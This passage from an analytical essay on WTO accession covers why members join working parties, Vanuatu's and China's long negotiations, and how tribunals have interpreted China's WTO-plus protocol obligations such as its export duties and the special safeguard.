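Kennard proposes a different motive, which is to influence later decisions on the same policy. In Kennard's model, two committees decide in turn on a policy, and a single member can block it. Some members want whatever the evidence supports, while others oppose the policy regardless. The second committee sees what the first decided but not why. It gives a rejection some weight because the first committee might have had evidence against the policy, though one member might simply have opposed it regardless. A self-interested decision can therefore become a precedent, so a member that cares about a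 policy has reason to take part when the policy first comes up. One of Kennard's examples is China's promise to abolish most export taxes. Few members had made such a commitment before, and Ukraine, Montenegro and Tajikistan later made similar ones.

To test this, Kennard collected 30,062 questions and replies from 33 accessions, used software to sort them into 100 topics, and checked whether members that were not yet in a working party joined within six months of each set of documents. Kennard left out EU countries because they act as a bloc. When the topics were 10% further from those of all previous accessions, by the study's measure, the odds of joining were about 20% higher. When they were 10% further from the topics of working parties that the member had already sat on, the odds were about 18% lower. Members thus tended to join when an issue was new to the WTO but familiar to them.

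Trade still mattered, though its estimated effect was small. Twice as much trade between the two countries was associated with roughly 3% higher odds of joining. Neumayer's export rivalry measure initially showed a stronger link, with a rise of 0.1 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 associated with about 46% higher odds. But when Kennard included all the competing explanations together, that figure fell to about 25% and was no longer statistically significant. Kennard's own two measures remained significant in every version.

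This weakens Neumayer's explanation but doesn't refute it. Kennard studies who joins a working party, and many members never bargain over tariffs. The minority that do may well be the ones with rival exporters. Morocco, for example, might join to learn about a new rule on services, while a large farm exporter might join because it wants to sell grain.

Kennard disagrees more directly with Davis and Wilf on politics. Davis and Wilf report that applicants closer to the United States had smaller working parties. Kennard finds that members were more likely to join the working party of an applicant with a more American-leaning voting record at the UN. Kennard covers only the WTO period and controls for trade and income, while Davis and Wilf's figure is a raw correlation that includes the GATT years. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether close ties to powerful members would reduce the number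 of negotiators an applicant faces.

### Vanuatu and the guidelines for the poorest applicants

A small, poor country can have a difficult accession, although everything so far implies that it should be easy because the country's market is worth little and its exports threaten nobody. The best-known example is Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had about 200,000 people at the time. It applied in 1995 and concluded its negotiations in 2001, but its government stopped the process just before members were due to approve its accession, and it was still outside the WTO eight years later.

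Critics of the accession process see Vanuatu's case as a sign that existing members ask too much of countries that cannot refuse. Grammling calls the process unfair and dominated by power, and notes that many of the 25 governments that had joined by 2009 made commitments beyond those of existing members at similar levels of development. Grammling proposes prohibiting bilateral negotiations and banning obligations that go beyond the general rules.

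The halt is weaker evidence than the general pattern. A small government may stop because the terms are too hard, but also because opinion at home has turned or because it lacks the staff to carry out its promises. Banning bilateral talks would not remove the veto. An incumbent that wanted cheaper tractors could still raise the matter in the working party and block consensus until it was satisfied, although it would have to do so in front of the other members.

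Members chose a milder response in December 2002, when the General Council adopted guidelines to back up their promise of priority for least-developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states. The Council asked members to show restraint in seeking concessions and to take account of what existing least-developed members had committed to, but it set no figures. Grammling concludes that the three least-developed countries that joined next, Nepal, Cambodia and Cape Verde, did not benefit enough from the guidelines. But the guidelines had less than a year to influence the terms for Nepal and Cambodia, which members approved in September 2003.

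Pelc's finding that members show restraint towards the poorest applicants is consistent with Grammling's, because Pelc compares poor applicants with richer ones, while Grammling compares them with equally poor incumbents, many of which entered through the GATT with few commitments. A least-developed applicant can get better terms than a middle-income one and still accept much heavier commitments than an equally poor incumbent did.

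In July 2012 the General Council added tariff targets to the guidelines. A least-developed applicant should bind all its farm tariffs at an average of 50%, and 95% of its other tariff lines at an average of 35%. This gives its negotiators a figure to cite when a member asks for 10% on tractors. But the figures are averages, so members can still push for low ceilings on the products they care about. The guidelines also keep the bilateral talks and the consensus rule, so a member that wants more can still decline to sign.

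The new benchmarks came too late for Vanuatu. After it resumed its accession, members approved its terms in October 2011, and it joined in August 2012, 17 years after it applied. The benchmarks have not made accession reliably quick. Comoros did most of its negotiating after 2012 and also took 17 years.

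## Why China's accession took fifteen years

Unlike Vanuatu, China had a market that exporters around the world wanted to enter and goods that manufacturers in many member countries feared. Existing members therefore had reason to ask for large concessions, but China was large enough to hold out for years. It asked to resume its membership of the GATT on 10 July 1986 and joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. The WTO's report on the accession lists 38 formal meetings of the working party, which the Swiss ambassador Pierre-Louis Girard chaired throughout.

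Political crises interrupted the talks in 1989 and 1999. In most other years, the two sides disagreed about how much China should concede and how quickly.

### A request to return

The Republic of China was one of the GATT's 23 original parties. Its Nationalist government fled to Taiwan after losing the civil war to the Communists in 1949, and withdrew from the treaty in 1950. *Enter the Dragon* (Bhala 2000), a history of the negotiation, explains that Beijing considered this withdrawal void because the Nationalists no longer represented China. Beijing therefore asked to resume China's old seat rather than to accede. If China had never validly left, Beijing could argue that it did not have to make new commitments in return for membership.

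Other members treated China much like any applicant, with a working party from March 1987 and a protocol to negotiate. The People's Republic had taken over China's place at the UN in 1971. According to O'Neill, in *Inside the negotiating process*, Long Yongtu, who later led the Chinese negotiating team, said China could have had the GATT seat that year by sending a simple letter.

At first, China may have hoped for quick approval in return for relatively few concessions. SUNS (1990), a trade news service in Geneva, suggested this might be why China had kept a low profile in the Uruguay Round. By early 1989 the United States had discussed a draft protocol with China and shown it to other governments, according to a British Foreign Office file, *Relations between Hong Kong and Macau* (FCO 1989). The working party planned to discuss draft terms that July.

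In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, and the United States and the European Community had the July meeting on China's bid postponed. A GATT spokesman said the postponement was not a sanction (Los Angeles Times, *GATT Delays Action on China Bid*, 1989). The British file gives a more practical reason: other governments saw no point in continuing until the future of China's economic reforms was clearer.

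Some contact continued. The United States invited Chinese officials to Washington in September to discuss the application. In November, China sent the working party an explanation of recent changes in its trade rules. But the working party made little progress until 1992, when the GATT Council agreed to move China's application forward. According to SUNS (1992), China in return let members consider Taiwan's application, on condition that they approved China's first.

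The 1989 draft was an American text that others had seen only informally, so it might not have led to a quick agreement. If it had, China would have been a GATT party when the WTO replaced the GATT, and could have become an original WTO member under Article XI without a second examination.

### The race to become a founder

Until 1992, the working party was still trying to understand China's largely planned economy. That year, the Communist Party adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy", and serious bargaining over terms began, according to Hongyi Lai's *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (2001).

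By March 1993 the United States had made two demands that it never dropped. It wanted China to commit to market pricing, and to let other members restrict surges of Chinese exports until China had done so, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). China wanted the leniency that GATT rules gave developing countries. It also wanted to be a founding member of the WTO, due to open on 1 January 1995.

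In June 1994 China promised a package of concessions but tied their timing to becoming a founding member of the WTO, according to SUNS (1994). The deadline was meant to pressure the governments China was negotiating with. It probably did more to weaken China's position, because those governments now knew how much China's leaders wanted to meet the deadline and had little to lose themselves if it passed.

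Founding status had hardly any legal value. *WTO Start-Off Without China, But Doors Not Closed* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that trade diplomats suggested both sides had misjudged it. By making entry by the founding date a matter of prestige, China had encouraged the United States and others to think it would accept any terms. They were wrong, and 1994 ended without a deal.

The dispute over foreign banks shows how the demands grew. China first offered to let them open in coastal areas. The other side, presumably the United States, asked for Beijing and some important inland cities, and in December 1994 China offered Beijing and 10 to 12 provincial capitals. The next request was to open the whole country. Long complained that the targets kept moving and asked whether foreign banks really expected to set up in Inner Mongolia.

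When the talks failed, China kept its offers open but said it would not start any new bilateral talks. It also refused to carry out its Uruguay Round commitments until it was a member.

An AI agency with a fixed launch date could create the same problem. This is an inference, but if a government publicly staked its prestige on being a founder, other governments would have a reason to raise their demands as the date approached.

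### The dispute over developing-country status

China claimed developing-country status, which would have given it longer transition periods and more freedom to subsidise. The United States rejected the claim because of the size of China's trade. In 1996 the European Union suggested that, as a compromise, China accept some obligations on entry and negotiate a timetable for the rest. That December China dropped its demand for comprehensive status and asked for transition periods only in industries that would have serious difficulty adjusting.

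China's offers improved over the next year. It had first wanted 15 years to phase out import quotas on cars, then 12, and now offered to do so in eight. It also agreed to give up farm export subsidies, although a developing country could have kept them for a time. The United States still found many of the promises vague. For instance, China said it would end unlawful subsidies but would not say clearly who received them.

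China revived its claim to developing-country status in the autumn of 1999. According to Hongyi Lai, the claim nearly broke up that year's final talks before the American side gave way. The victory was mostly symbolic. In the working party report, China asserts its right to all the special treatment available to developing countries, while some members call for a "pragmatic approach", taken one agreement at a time. According to the US Trade Representative's *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, China accepted a cap on farm support below the one for developing countries.

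### The offer of April 1999

China made its largest concessions when Premier Zhu Rongji visited Washington in April 1999. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999) reconstructs the decision from anonymous interviews with Chinese observers. President Clinton reportedly wrote to President Jiang Zemin three times between November 1998 and February 1999, urging a quick agreement. In late February, an enlarged meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, apparently approved broad concessions.

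Clinton turned the offer down. His foreign policy advisers and his trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, wanted to accept it, but his domestic advisers argued that Congress would reject any deal without more protection for American unions and industries. Congress was already angry over allegations that China had stolen nuclear secrets and made illegal campaign donations. Clinton asked for longer protection for textiles and stronger assurances against import surges, and Zhu went home with only an agricultural agreement.

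Within a week, Clinton telephoned Zhu and promised to get China into the WTO by the end of the year. By then the American trade office had published a 17-page list of what it said Zhu had offered. Chinese ministries that had kept quiet before the trip now attacked the concessions, and China disowned parts of the list. In May an American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and China suspended the talks until September.

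### What seven months changed

The two governments signed a bilateral agreement in Beijing on 15 November 1999. According to China Daily, the American delegation had packed to leave when officials called it back that morning, and Zhu then took over the negotiation for three hours. The table compares the agreement with earlier positions, using figures from Bhala and, for banks in 1994, from Raghavan. The April column follows the American list, parts of which China disputed.

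| Issue | Mid-1990s | April 1999 offer | November 1999 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average industrial tariff | About 35% on all goods in force | 9.44% by 2005 | 9.4% by 2005 |
| Car tariffs | 80–100% in force | 25% by 2005 | 25% by July 2006 |
| Where foreign banks may operate | Coast, Beijing and 10–12 provincial capitals | Whole country within five years | Whole country within five years |
| Foreign stakes in telecoms | Banned, except for 25% in two trial ventures | 49%, or 51% in paging and value-added services | 49%, or 50% in paging and value-added services |
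| Special safeguard against Chinese exports | US demand since 1993 | Length unsettled | 12 years |

The last two columns barely differ. China got an extra year to lower its car tariffs in exchange for letting foreign companies finance car purchases as soon as it joined. The United States dropped its demand to keep textile quotas until 2010, but won a special textile safeguard until the end of 2008. Fewsmith judged the November agreement roughly as strong as the one Clinton had refused.

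The larger change came between 1994 and 1999. Many of the terms are older than the WTO, so the missed founding date does not explain them. By December 1994 the two sides had agreed in substance on sections of a draft protocol covering transparency, state trading, price controls and the uniform application of trade rules, all of which the final terms also cover. The draft already followed the form of a WTO protocol. The other side had also already asked for foreign banks to be allowed to operate throughout the country. China refused this in 1994 and agreed to it in 1999, so on banking, at least, it was China's position that changed.

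Other requests were new or had become much more detailed. Between 1996 and 1998 the United States pressed China to let foreign companies run their own distribution networks and buy into telecom companies. China's economy and trade had also grown, so these markets were worth more to exporters. Other members might therefore have raised their demands even if China had been a founder. China was already cutting tariffs before it had any obligation to the WTO. Its average industrial tariff fell from 42.7% in 1992 to 16.7% in September 1999.

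Missing the WTO's start in 1995 left China less time to phase in its obligations. Many WTO agreements gave members several years from 1995 to do this. With some exceptions, China's protocol applied these timetables as if it had joined at the start, so much of the time had run out by 2001.

### Brussels, Congress and Mexico

China still had to satisfy the other incumbents, about forty of which had asked for bilateral deals. Under the MFN rule, the European Union would receive whatever the United States had won, so it could concentrate on its own priorities. Chinese negotiators were slow to answer its demands, which raised doubts in late 1999 about whether China was still interested. The two sides reached a deal in May 2000 but did not settle the last bilateral issues until June 2001.

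In the same month, the US House of Representatives voted for permanent normal trade relations, the American name for lasting MFN treatment. Until then, US law had required a review of China's MFN status every year. Congress did not have to approve China's accession itself, but WTO rules require MFN treatment without such reviews. If Congress had refused to make the change, the United States would probably have had to invoke non-application. Congress had a strong reason to avoid this, because American exporters could then have lost the right to terms their own government had negotiated, while European and Japanese competitors enjoyed them.

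Even with the largest members satisfied, the working party took until September 2001 to finish. The South China Morning Post reported that disputes over farm subsidies were among the causes of the delay. *China WTO accession terms settled* (Raghavan, 2001) describes several others, including a dispute over insurance. The American insurer AIG already owned its Chinese business outright and wanted to open branches on the same basis. The European Union, whose insurers had to form joint ventures, argued that the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule entitled them to equal treatment. The parties agreed on wording that each could interpret in its own way.

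The Dominican Republic and Honduras had negotiated lower Chinese tariffs on beer and sugar than other members had, and China would have to give those rates to every member. The two countries would not reword their deals, so China would have to join first and renegotiate afterwards.

Mexico was the last WTO member to sign a bilateral deal with China. It had anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on more than 1,400 categories of Chinese goods, reportedly in breach of WTO rules. Mexico wanted 15 years to remove them, and China offered five. They settled on six, although Raghavan's article also gives the figure as eight.

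Mexico had said it would not block China's entry but would invoke non-application if the talks failed, leaving China without WTO rights in the Mexican market. That would have hurt China much less than a veto, but China evidently preferred to make concessions to avoid it, and Mexico got what other diplomats called a very good deal. Ministers approved China's terms of entry in Doha on 10 November 2001.

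### Weighing the causes of delay

China's planned economy clearly affected the terms. GATT rules assumed that prices and companies responded to markets, and American negotiators said in the mid-1990s that the state still controlled three-quarters of the Chinese economy. This explains why the examination was long and why members wanted special safeguards. It explains less well why the talks took until 2001, because the working party had been ready to discuss draft terms in 1989, when China's economy was less market-based than when the talks failed in 1994.

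Members' fear of Chinese exports is well documented, and developing countries shared it. An American textile association claimed that ending quotas in 2005 rather than 2010 would cost 154,500 jobs. The US International Trade Commission, a government agency, estimated that the tariff cuts Zhu offered would have a negligible effect on the American economy as a whole. But a few industries could still suffer large losses, and those industries had influence in Congress. The fear of exports and American domestic politics were therefore partly the same cause of delay in April 1999.

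The best evidence for the effect of US politics is that the United States accepted in November almost the same terms it had refused in April, a delay of at least seven months. Politics also helps explain the pause after 1989, but doubts about China's reforms contributed too, so American obstruction cannot explain the whole pause.

The change from the GATT to the WTO added obligations on services and intellectual property, but it probably explains less of the delay than its timing suggests, because negotiators were already working with the new rules in 1994. China formally applied to the WTO in December 1995 and joined six years later. This was well below the median of about nine years for WTO accessions, though China had already spent eight years in GATT talks.

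Disagreement inside China may account for much of the slow progress between 1995 and 1998. Fewsmith argues that Li Peng, the premier until March 1998, sided with the ministries that resisted and kept China's offers far below what the United States would accept. Hongyi Lai writes that the committee meant to coordinate the ministries lacked the power to do so, and that the government dissolved it in 1998. The army feared foreign control of telecoms, and state companies feared losing their markets. Both accounts depend partly on anonymous interviews or unconfirmed press reports. But the timing supports them, because China's offers improved sharply after the top leaders took over the negotiations in early 1999, while the main American demands had changed little.

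### Why China's leaders accepted hard terms

China ended up with an average bound tariff of 10%. Brazil's was 31.4% and India's was 49%, according to Shaffer and Gao in *How China Took on the United States and Europe at the WTO*. Tariff ceilings in the United States and the European Union were lower than China's. China also accepted rules that made its exports easier to restrict than those of other members.

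China's leaders wanted to join partly for commercial reasons. By the end of 1998, 23 countries had opened 327 anti-dumping cases against Chinese goods, often using tougher standards than the WTO would have allowed. Exports hardly grew in the first nine months of 1999, and foreign investment fell. The leaders also expected the terms of entry to get worse. A new round of trade talks was due to begin, and Zhu reportedly warned Jiang that China would have to concede much more if it did not join within a year. Their political reasons included international prestige and the wish to enter before Taiwan.

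The best-known explanation is that reformers wanted outside pressure. Suppose a premier wants to end a state company's monopoly, but the ministry that owns the company objects. If the government has promised other countries that it will open the market, the ministry has to argue for breaking a treaty that protects all of China's exporters. The reform also becomes harder for a later government to reverse. But when Zhu became premier in 1998, he thought foreign competition would put too much pressure on state companies while he was restructuring them. According to Fewsmith, he changed his mind after meeting resistance at home.

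*The WTO and the Rule of Law in China* (2023), by a former trade counsel to the US Senate Finance Committee, also says that Jiang and Zhu used accession to push through domestic reforms. The argument is persuasive for banking and telecoms, where powerful ministries defended closed markets, but less so for tariffs, which China had cut steeply on its own. It also suggests that the reformers wanted some of the "concessions" and thought they were giving up less than the hard terms imply.

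Online critics called Zhu a traitor, and some compared his offer to the Twenty-One Demands, with which Japan tried to make China a colony in 1915. Leftist scholars described the WTO as part of a Western "soft war". Officials had more practical objections. They wanted more time for young industries, and the mayor of Jinan, home to a large truck maker, claimed that each percentage point cut from tariffs would give foreign goods five more points of market share. Some officials argued that China already had most-favored-nation treatment through bilateral treaties and had more bargaining power outside a system of binding dispute settlement.

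Accession risked social unrest. In February 2000 more than 20,000 miners and relatives rioted at Yangjiazhangzi, in the north-east, after the government closed a state mine to prepare for joining the WTO. It had offered the workers about $68 for each year of service.

The leaders dealt with the opposition mainly by keeping it out of the decision. They told the media to avoid sensational coverage and left the final choices to a small group. Six ministries complained that nobody had consulted them about the April offer, according to Hongyi Lai, although some of Fewsmith's later interviews contradicted similar claims. Secrecy helped the leaders close the deal, but they then needed many of the same ministries to help carry it out.

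## Extra obligations in accession protocols and how tribunals read them

The terms China's leaders had accepted became part of WTO law through the country's accession protocol. Earlier protocols were each about two pages of standard text, and each applicant's specific commitments were in its working party report. China's protocol has 11 pages, 17 sections of substantive rules and nine annexes, and it makes 143 of the 343 paragraphs in China's working party report binding, according to Qin's *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (2003).

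Many of these provisions only confirm existing WTO rules. Others demand more of China (WTO-plus) or protect its exports less (WTO-minus).

### How a protocol becomes binding

Section 1.2 of China's protocol makes the protocol and the listed paragraphs of the report "an integral part of the WTO Agreement". Any member can therefore bring a dispute against China for breaking a promise in the protocol, just as it could for a breach of the GATT. Under WTO rules, a breach is presumed to harm the member that complains, so China would have to prove that its breach did no harm.

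Paragraphs outside the list do not bind anyone. In paragraph 18 of the report, China made an unqualified promise to treat Chinese companies, foreign companies and foreign individuals in China the same. In paragraph 17, its representative had said that promises of this kind would be subject to the other terms of the protocol. The list includes paragraph 18 but not paragraph 17, so the promise binds China without that limit. Qin thinks the government probably never intended to accept such a broad duty.

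Some of the obligations were hard to carry out from the start. China must translate all its trade rules, including those of local governments, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after they take effect. No general WTO rule requires this. By December 2002 the US Trade Representative was reporting that China had fallen behind, largely because it had issued so many new laws that year.

The table covers the five provisions that mattered most in later disputes and reviews.

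| Section | What applies to ordinary members | What applied to China | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, trading rights | They may reserve trade in a product for state companies | Any company could trade in almost any good by December 2004 | No end date |
| 11.3, export duties | They may tax exports | No export taxes except on 84 products, with maximum rates | No end date |
| 15, anti-dumping | Importing countries normally use the exporter's home prices | Importing countries could use prices from outside China | Key provision expired in December 2016 |
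| 16, special safeguard | Emergency limits generally cover all suppliers | Members could restrict Chinese goods alone | December 2013 |
| 18, compliance review | Periodic reviews of trade policy | Eight yearly reviews and a final one | 2011 |

### Trading rights and *China – Publications*

GATT rules let a government give state companies the sole right to import a product if they buy and sell on commercial terms. Before accession, only about 35,000 Chinese companies had permission to trade abroad. Section 5.1 of China's accession protocol required it to give all enterprises in China the right to import and export within three years, and section 5.2 extended that right to foreigners, even those with no business in the country. China could still reserve imports of 84 products, including grain, tobacco and fertiliser, for state companies. In 2004 it replaced its approval system with a simple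 registration.

China did not open imports of books, newspapers, films and recordings, although none of them is on the list of 84 products. Qin (2011), in *Pushing the Limits of Global Governance*, explains that the state companies that import these goods also censor them. China's leaders are unlikely to have cared less about controlling foreign publications than about controlling vegetable oil, which is on the list. Qin concludes that the negotiators forgot to list publications, films and recordings, perhaps because they took the exclusion for granted.

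The United States brought a dispute against China in April 2007. In its defence, China invoked Article XX of the GATT, which lists general exceptions to GATT obligations. A member may, for example, restrict trade where necessary to protect public morals or health, or as part of conserving exhaustible natural resources. The tribunal had to decide whether these exceptions could also excuse a breach of China's accession protocol.

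The Appellate Body, the standing tribunal that heard appeals from WTO dispute panels, ruled in December 2009 that China could invoke Article XX in this case. Section 5.1 opens by preserving "China's right to regulate trade" in ways that WTO rules allow. The judges read this phrase as a link to the GATT's exceptions. China still lost because it failed to show that censorship required a state monopoly on imports. Officials could check the content themselves, whoever imported the goods.

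China had until 19 March 2011 to comply, but the changes it had made by that April fell short. The ruling still allowed China to ban any book. But Qin argues that Chinese censorship works through vague rules and informal instructions, which the Communist Party can enforce most easily through companies whose managers it controls. Opening the import business would therefore have forced the government to change how it censored.

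### Export duties without exceptions

The GATT forbids export quotas but allows export taxes, although either can keep raw materials in the country. Most members can tax exports to support local manufacturers or slow the depletion of a mine. China gave up that freedom for all but 84 products. At least fifteen of the members that joined by negotiation have accepted special obligations on export duties, but China's are among the broadest.

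In *China – Raw Materials*, the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged Chinese taxes and quotas on exports of nine materials, including bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. China argued that it was conserving natural resources and protecting public health. The Appellate Body ruled that the exceptions in Article XX of the GATT could not excuse a breach of section 11.3. That section refers to the GATT's article on customs fees and to an annex of exempt products, but not to Article XX, and it has nothing like the opening words of section 5.1. The judges thought it reasonable to assume that negotiators who wanted the exceptions to apply would have written them in. WTO members adopted the ruling in February 2012.

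Three weeks later the United States, the European Union and Japan brought *China – Rare Earths*, which concerned rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China now argued that each section of the protocol belonged with the WTO agreement on the same subject, so the GATT's exceptions applied to section 11.3. One panelist agreed that the exceptions should be available, but the other two did not. In 2014 the Appellate Body also rejected China's argument. It held that the protocol is "an integral part" of the WTO Agreement, but that this does not automatically tie any of its sections to the GATT. Judges must examine each provision's wording, its context and the nature of the obligation. Even an express mention of Article XX would not by itself settle whether the exceptions apply.

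Oddly, these rulings allow China to invoke conservation to defend an export quota, which the GATT forbids to everyone, but not an export tax, which most other members can impose without giving any reason.

Qin (2012), in *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties*, calls the result irrational, because even the MFN rule is subject to Article XX. Qin argues that the judges should have read section 11.3 in light of the whole WTO Agreement, as the general law on treaties requires. An applicant negotiates against all the incumbents at once, and China had little experience of WTO law, so a missing phrase is weak evidence of what anyone intended. Qin also doubts that incumbents would have objected if China had asked for the exceptions.

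The Appellate Body had the better textual argument, because the contrast with section 5.1 comes from the same document. Qin's account of how the gap arose is still plausible, since neither side had an obvious reason to deny China an environmental exception. The exceptions would not have saved the measures in *China – Raw Materials*. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that Article XX applied to the export taxes and found that they still failed, partly because China had not similarly limited its own industries' use of the materials.

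Later applicants learned from this. Ukraine, which joined in 2008, included an explicit reference to Article XX in its commitment on export duties. Russia put its commitments in its tariff schedule, where the GATT's exceptions apply.

### Why the terms are hard to change

A member that wants to raise a bound tariff can renegotiate it under Article XXVIII of the GATT by offering the affected exporters lower tariffs on other goods. Members do this routinely. China's accession protocol has no procedure for renegotiating its obligations and no provision on amendment.

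In theory, members could amend the protocol in the same way as the rest of the WTO Agreement. They would have to agree to put the amendment forward, and then two-thirds of them would have to accept it. An amendment that alters members' rights binds only those that accept it, so the governments that won the export duty cases could refuse it and keep their rights under the old text.

Jiang (2020), in *'Greening' the WTO Ban on China's Export Duties*, looks for other ways to give China an environmental exception. Members could grant a waiver or adopt an official interpretation of section 11.3. Neither strictly needs consensus, but members avoid voting, so in practice China would need the consent of the governments that sued it. Members have received only one request for an official interpretation of WTO law, and the United States rejected it. A political solution looks unlikely at the moment.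 Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported in October 2026 that the Council had decided on none of the reforms before it.

The other route is through new rulings by the judges. The Appellate Body never openly overruled one of its own decisions, and it required panels to follow them unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. A later panel thought that an unworkable interpretation, or one that conflicted with another WTO provision, might be such a reason. Jiang prefers a less direct approach, in which the judges would find a material difference between a new case and the old ones. Qin (2010), in *The Challenge of Interpreting 'WTO-Plus' Provisions*, had already urged them to interpret the protocol together with the wider system of WTO rules. Both suggestions depended on a working appeals tribunal.

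### Third-country prices in anti-dumping cases

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its "normal value", which is usually its price in the exporter's own country. If dumped goods injure a domestic industry, the importing country may add a duty up to the dumping margin:

dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

Suppose a Chinese company sells a bicycle for $100 in China and $80 abroad. The margin is (100 − 80) ÷ 80, or 25%. A duty at that rate raises the import price to $100, the same as in China.

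Section 15 let the importing country replace the Chinese price with one from a third country. If a similar bicycle sells for $140 in that third country, the margin becomes (140 − 80) ÷ 80, or 75%, and the duty raises the import price from $80 to $140.

A company can face a duty under this method even if it charges foreigners no less than its customers at home. If it sold the bicycle for $100 everywhere, the ordinary method would give a margin of zero, but using the third-country price would give 40%. The company could avoid the duty only by charging $140 abroad, and it may not know which country the authorities will choose until they open a case.

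The argument for using outside prices is that the state may have held down Chinese prices, for example by making a state mill sell cheap steel to bicycle makers. But the third country's bicycles might also cost more because its wages are higher or its factories less efficient, and the method still counts the whole difference as dumping.

The GATT allows this kind of comparison for a country where the state has a complete or nearly complete monopoly of trade and fixes all domestic prices. China no longer fitted that description in 2001, so importing countries needed a special rule. Under section 15, they had to use Chinese prices or costs only if the producers could "clearly show" that market conditions prevailed in their industry. China could end the special treatment early by proving to an importing country that it was a market economy under that country's own law.

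The provision that let importing countries use outside prices when producers failed this test expired 15 years after accession, on 11 December 2016. The rest of the paragraph stayed in force, including an opening sentence that mentions methods "not based on a strict comparison" with Chinese prices. China took the expiry to mean that importing countries had to use its prices as they would any other country's. The United States and the European Union argued that they could still reject those prices if they had evidence that the market did not set them.

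The next day, China requested consultations with the EU, claiming that the EU's rules for non-market economies breached the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement. The USTR's summary of the case, *European Union – Measures Related to Price Comparison Methodologies*, lists Brazil, Canada, India and Mexico among the third parties.

The panel never published a ruling. China asked it to suspend its work in 2019, and a WTO panel loses its authority after a 12-month suspension, so the case lapsed in June 2020. Governments rarely stop cases they expect to win, but the meaning of the remaining text is still unsettled. By the time the case lapsed, the EU had replaced its list of non-market economies with a method that can apply to any country where the state significantly distorts prices.

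Section 15 has a similar rule for subsidy cases, and that rule has no expiry date. If a Chinese state bank lends to a manufacturer at 4% and the importing country decides that Chinese interest rates are unreliable, it may compare the loan with a foreign rate of, say, 9%. It then treats the five-point difference as a subsidy and can set a duty to offset it.

### The special safeguard and *US – Tyres*

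WTO rules let any member restrict imports temporarily when a sudden increase causes "serious injury" to a domestic industry. The restriction must generally apply to every supplier, so a government that wants to keep out one country's steel usually has to antagonize other steel exporters too.

Section 16 allowed members to restrict Chinese goods alone, and they had to show only "material injury", a lower standard. They first had to consult China for up to 60 days. If one member shut out Chinese tyres and the tyres went to a second member's market instead, the second could restrict them too. China had to wait two years before retaliating if its exports had grown only relative to the domestic industry, and three years if they had grown in absolute terms.

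In September 2009 the United States used this clause to add a 35% duty on Chinese tyres for cars and light trucks, which was to fall to 30% and then 25% over the next two years. China challenged the duty, arguing that imports were no longer rising fast enough to justify it and that the recession and American producers' own business decisions had caused much of the injury. A panel rejected all of China's claims in 2010, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2011. The judges held that imports had to be an important cause of the injury but did not have to be the only one.

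The lower standard probably helped the United States, which had lost a series of disputes over its ordinary safeguards, most recently on steel in 2003. The tyre duties ended in 2012, and section 16 expired on 11 December 2013.

### Yearly reviews of compliance

The WTO reviews every member's trade policies. When China joined, the four largest traders had a review every two years, the next 16 every four, and most of the rest every six. These reviews are meant to help members understand one another's policies, and the rules forbid using them as a basis for enforcement.

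Each year, 16 WTO councils and committees reviewed whether China was keeping its promises in their own subject areas, and the General Council then reviewed its record as a whole. Members could use the results in a dispute. China had to supply information before the reviews. The subsidies committee, for example, was entitled to details of price controls and of how state trading companies priced their exports, according to the WTO's *Chairman's Report to the Council for Trade in Goods* (2002).

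The United States had insisted on the reviews but gained little leverage from them. In the first year, China refused to answer written questions from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada in the committee on market access. It argued that the protocol did not require written answers and that the reviews were overloading its officials. The General Council finished its review that December without a conclusion or recommendation. By then China was a member, and a body that works by consensus was unlikely to criticise a member that objected.

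### What the collapse of appeals does to enforcement

Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals because the United States blocks new appointments. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again. The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and in October listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

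Panels still hear disputes, but a panel's report binds the parties only once members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The losing government can therefore block the report indefinitely by appealing to a tribunal that has no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". In November 2025, the EU announced an appeal against a report on its duties on Indonesian steel, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025).

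Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators from a pool of ten hear appeals between participants. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 62 members that account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom take part, but the United States does not.

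Whether a government can enforce China's protocol therefore depends on whether it has joined the interim appeal arrangement, as China and the EU have and the United States has not. If the EU wins a new case over export duties, China can appeal only to the arrangement's arbitrators, whose decision is binding. If the United States wins the same case, China can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, just as the United States can when China wins. Countries that join the WTO from now on will also accept long lists of commitments that an incumbent outside the arrangement will have no sure way to enforce through the WTO.

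The arbitrators could also interpret section 11.3 differently from the Appellate Body if a suitable case reached them. Their ruling would not bind the United States, which won both of the earlier cases.

### Do the extra terms create second-class members?

The number of commitment paragraphs varies widely. Russia's protocol incorporates 163, China's 143 and Viet Nam's 70, while the average in Kennard's data is 42. The number also varies within a single subject. Varyanik (2019), in *Framework for making and enforcing policies*, counted commitments on matters such as courts, local governments and the power to make trade rules. Of the 36 governments that had then joined under Article XII, 31 had made 64 such commitments in total. China made six, Viet Nam and Russia four each, and most others one or two. Ecuador, Bulgaria, Mongolia, Panama and North Macedonia made none.

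These totals are only a rough measure of the burden, because a paragraph may repeat an existing rule or may require a government to give up export taxes permanently. The founders have no commitment paragraphs.

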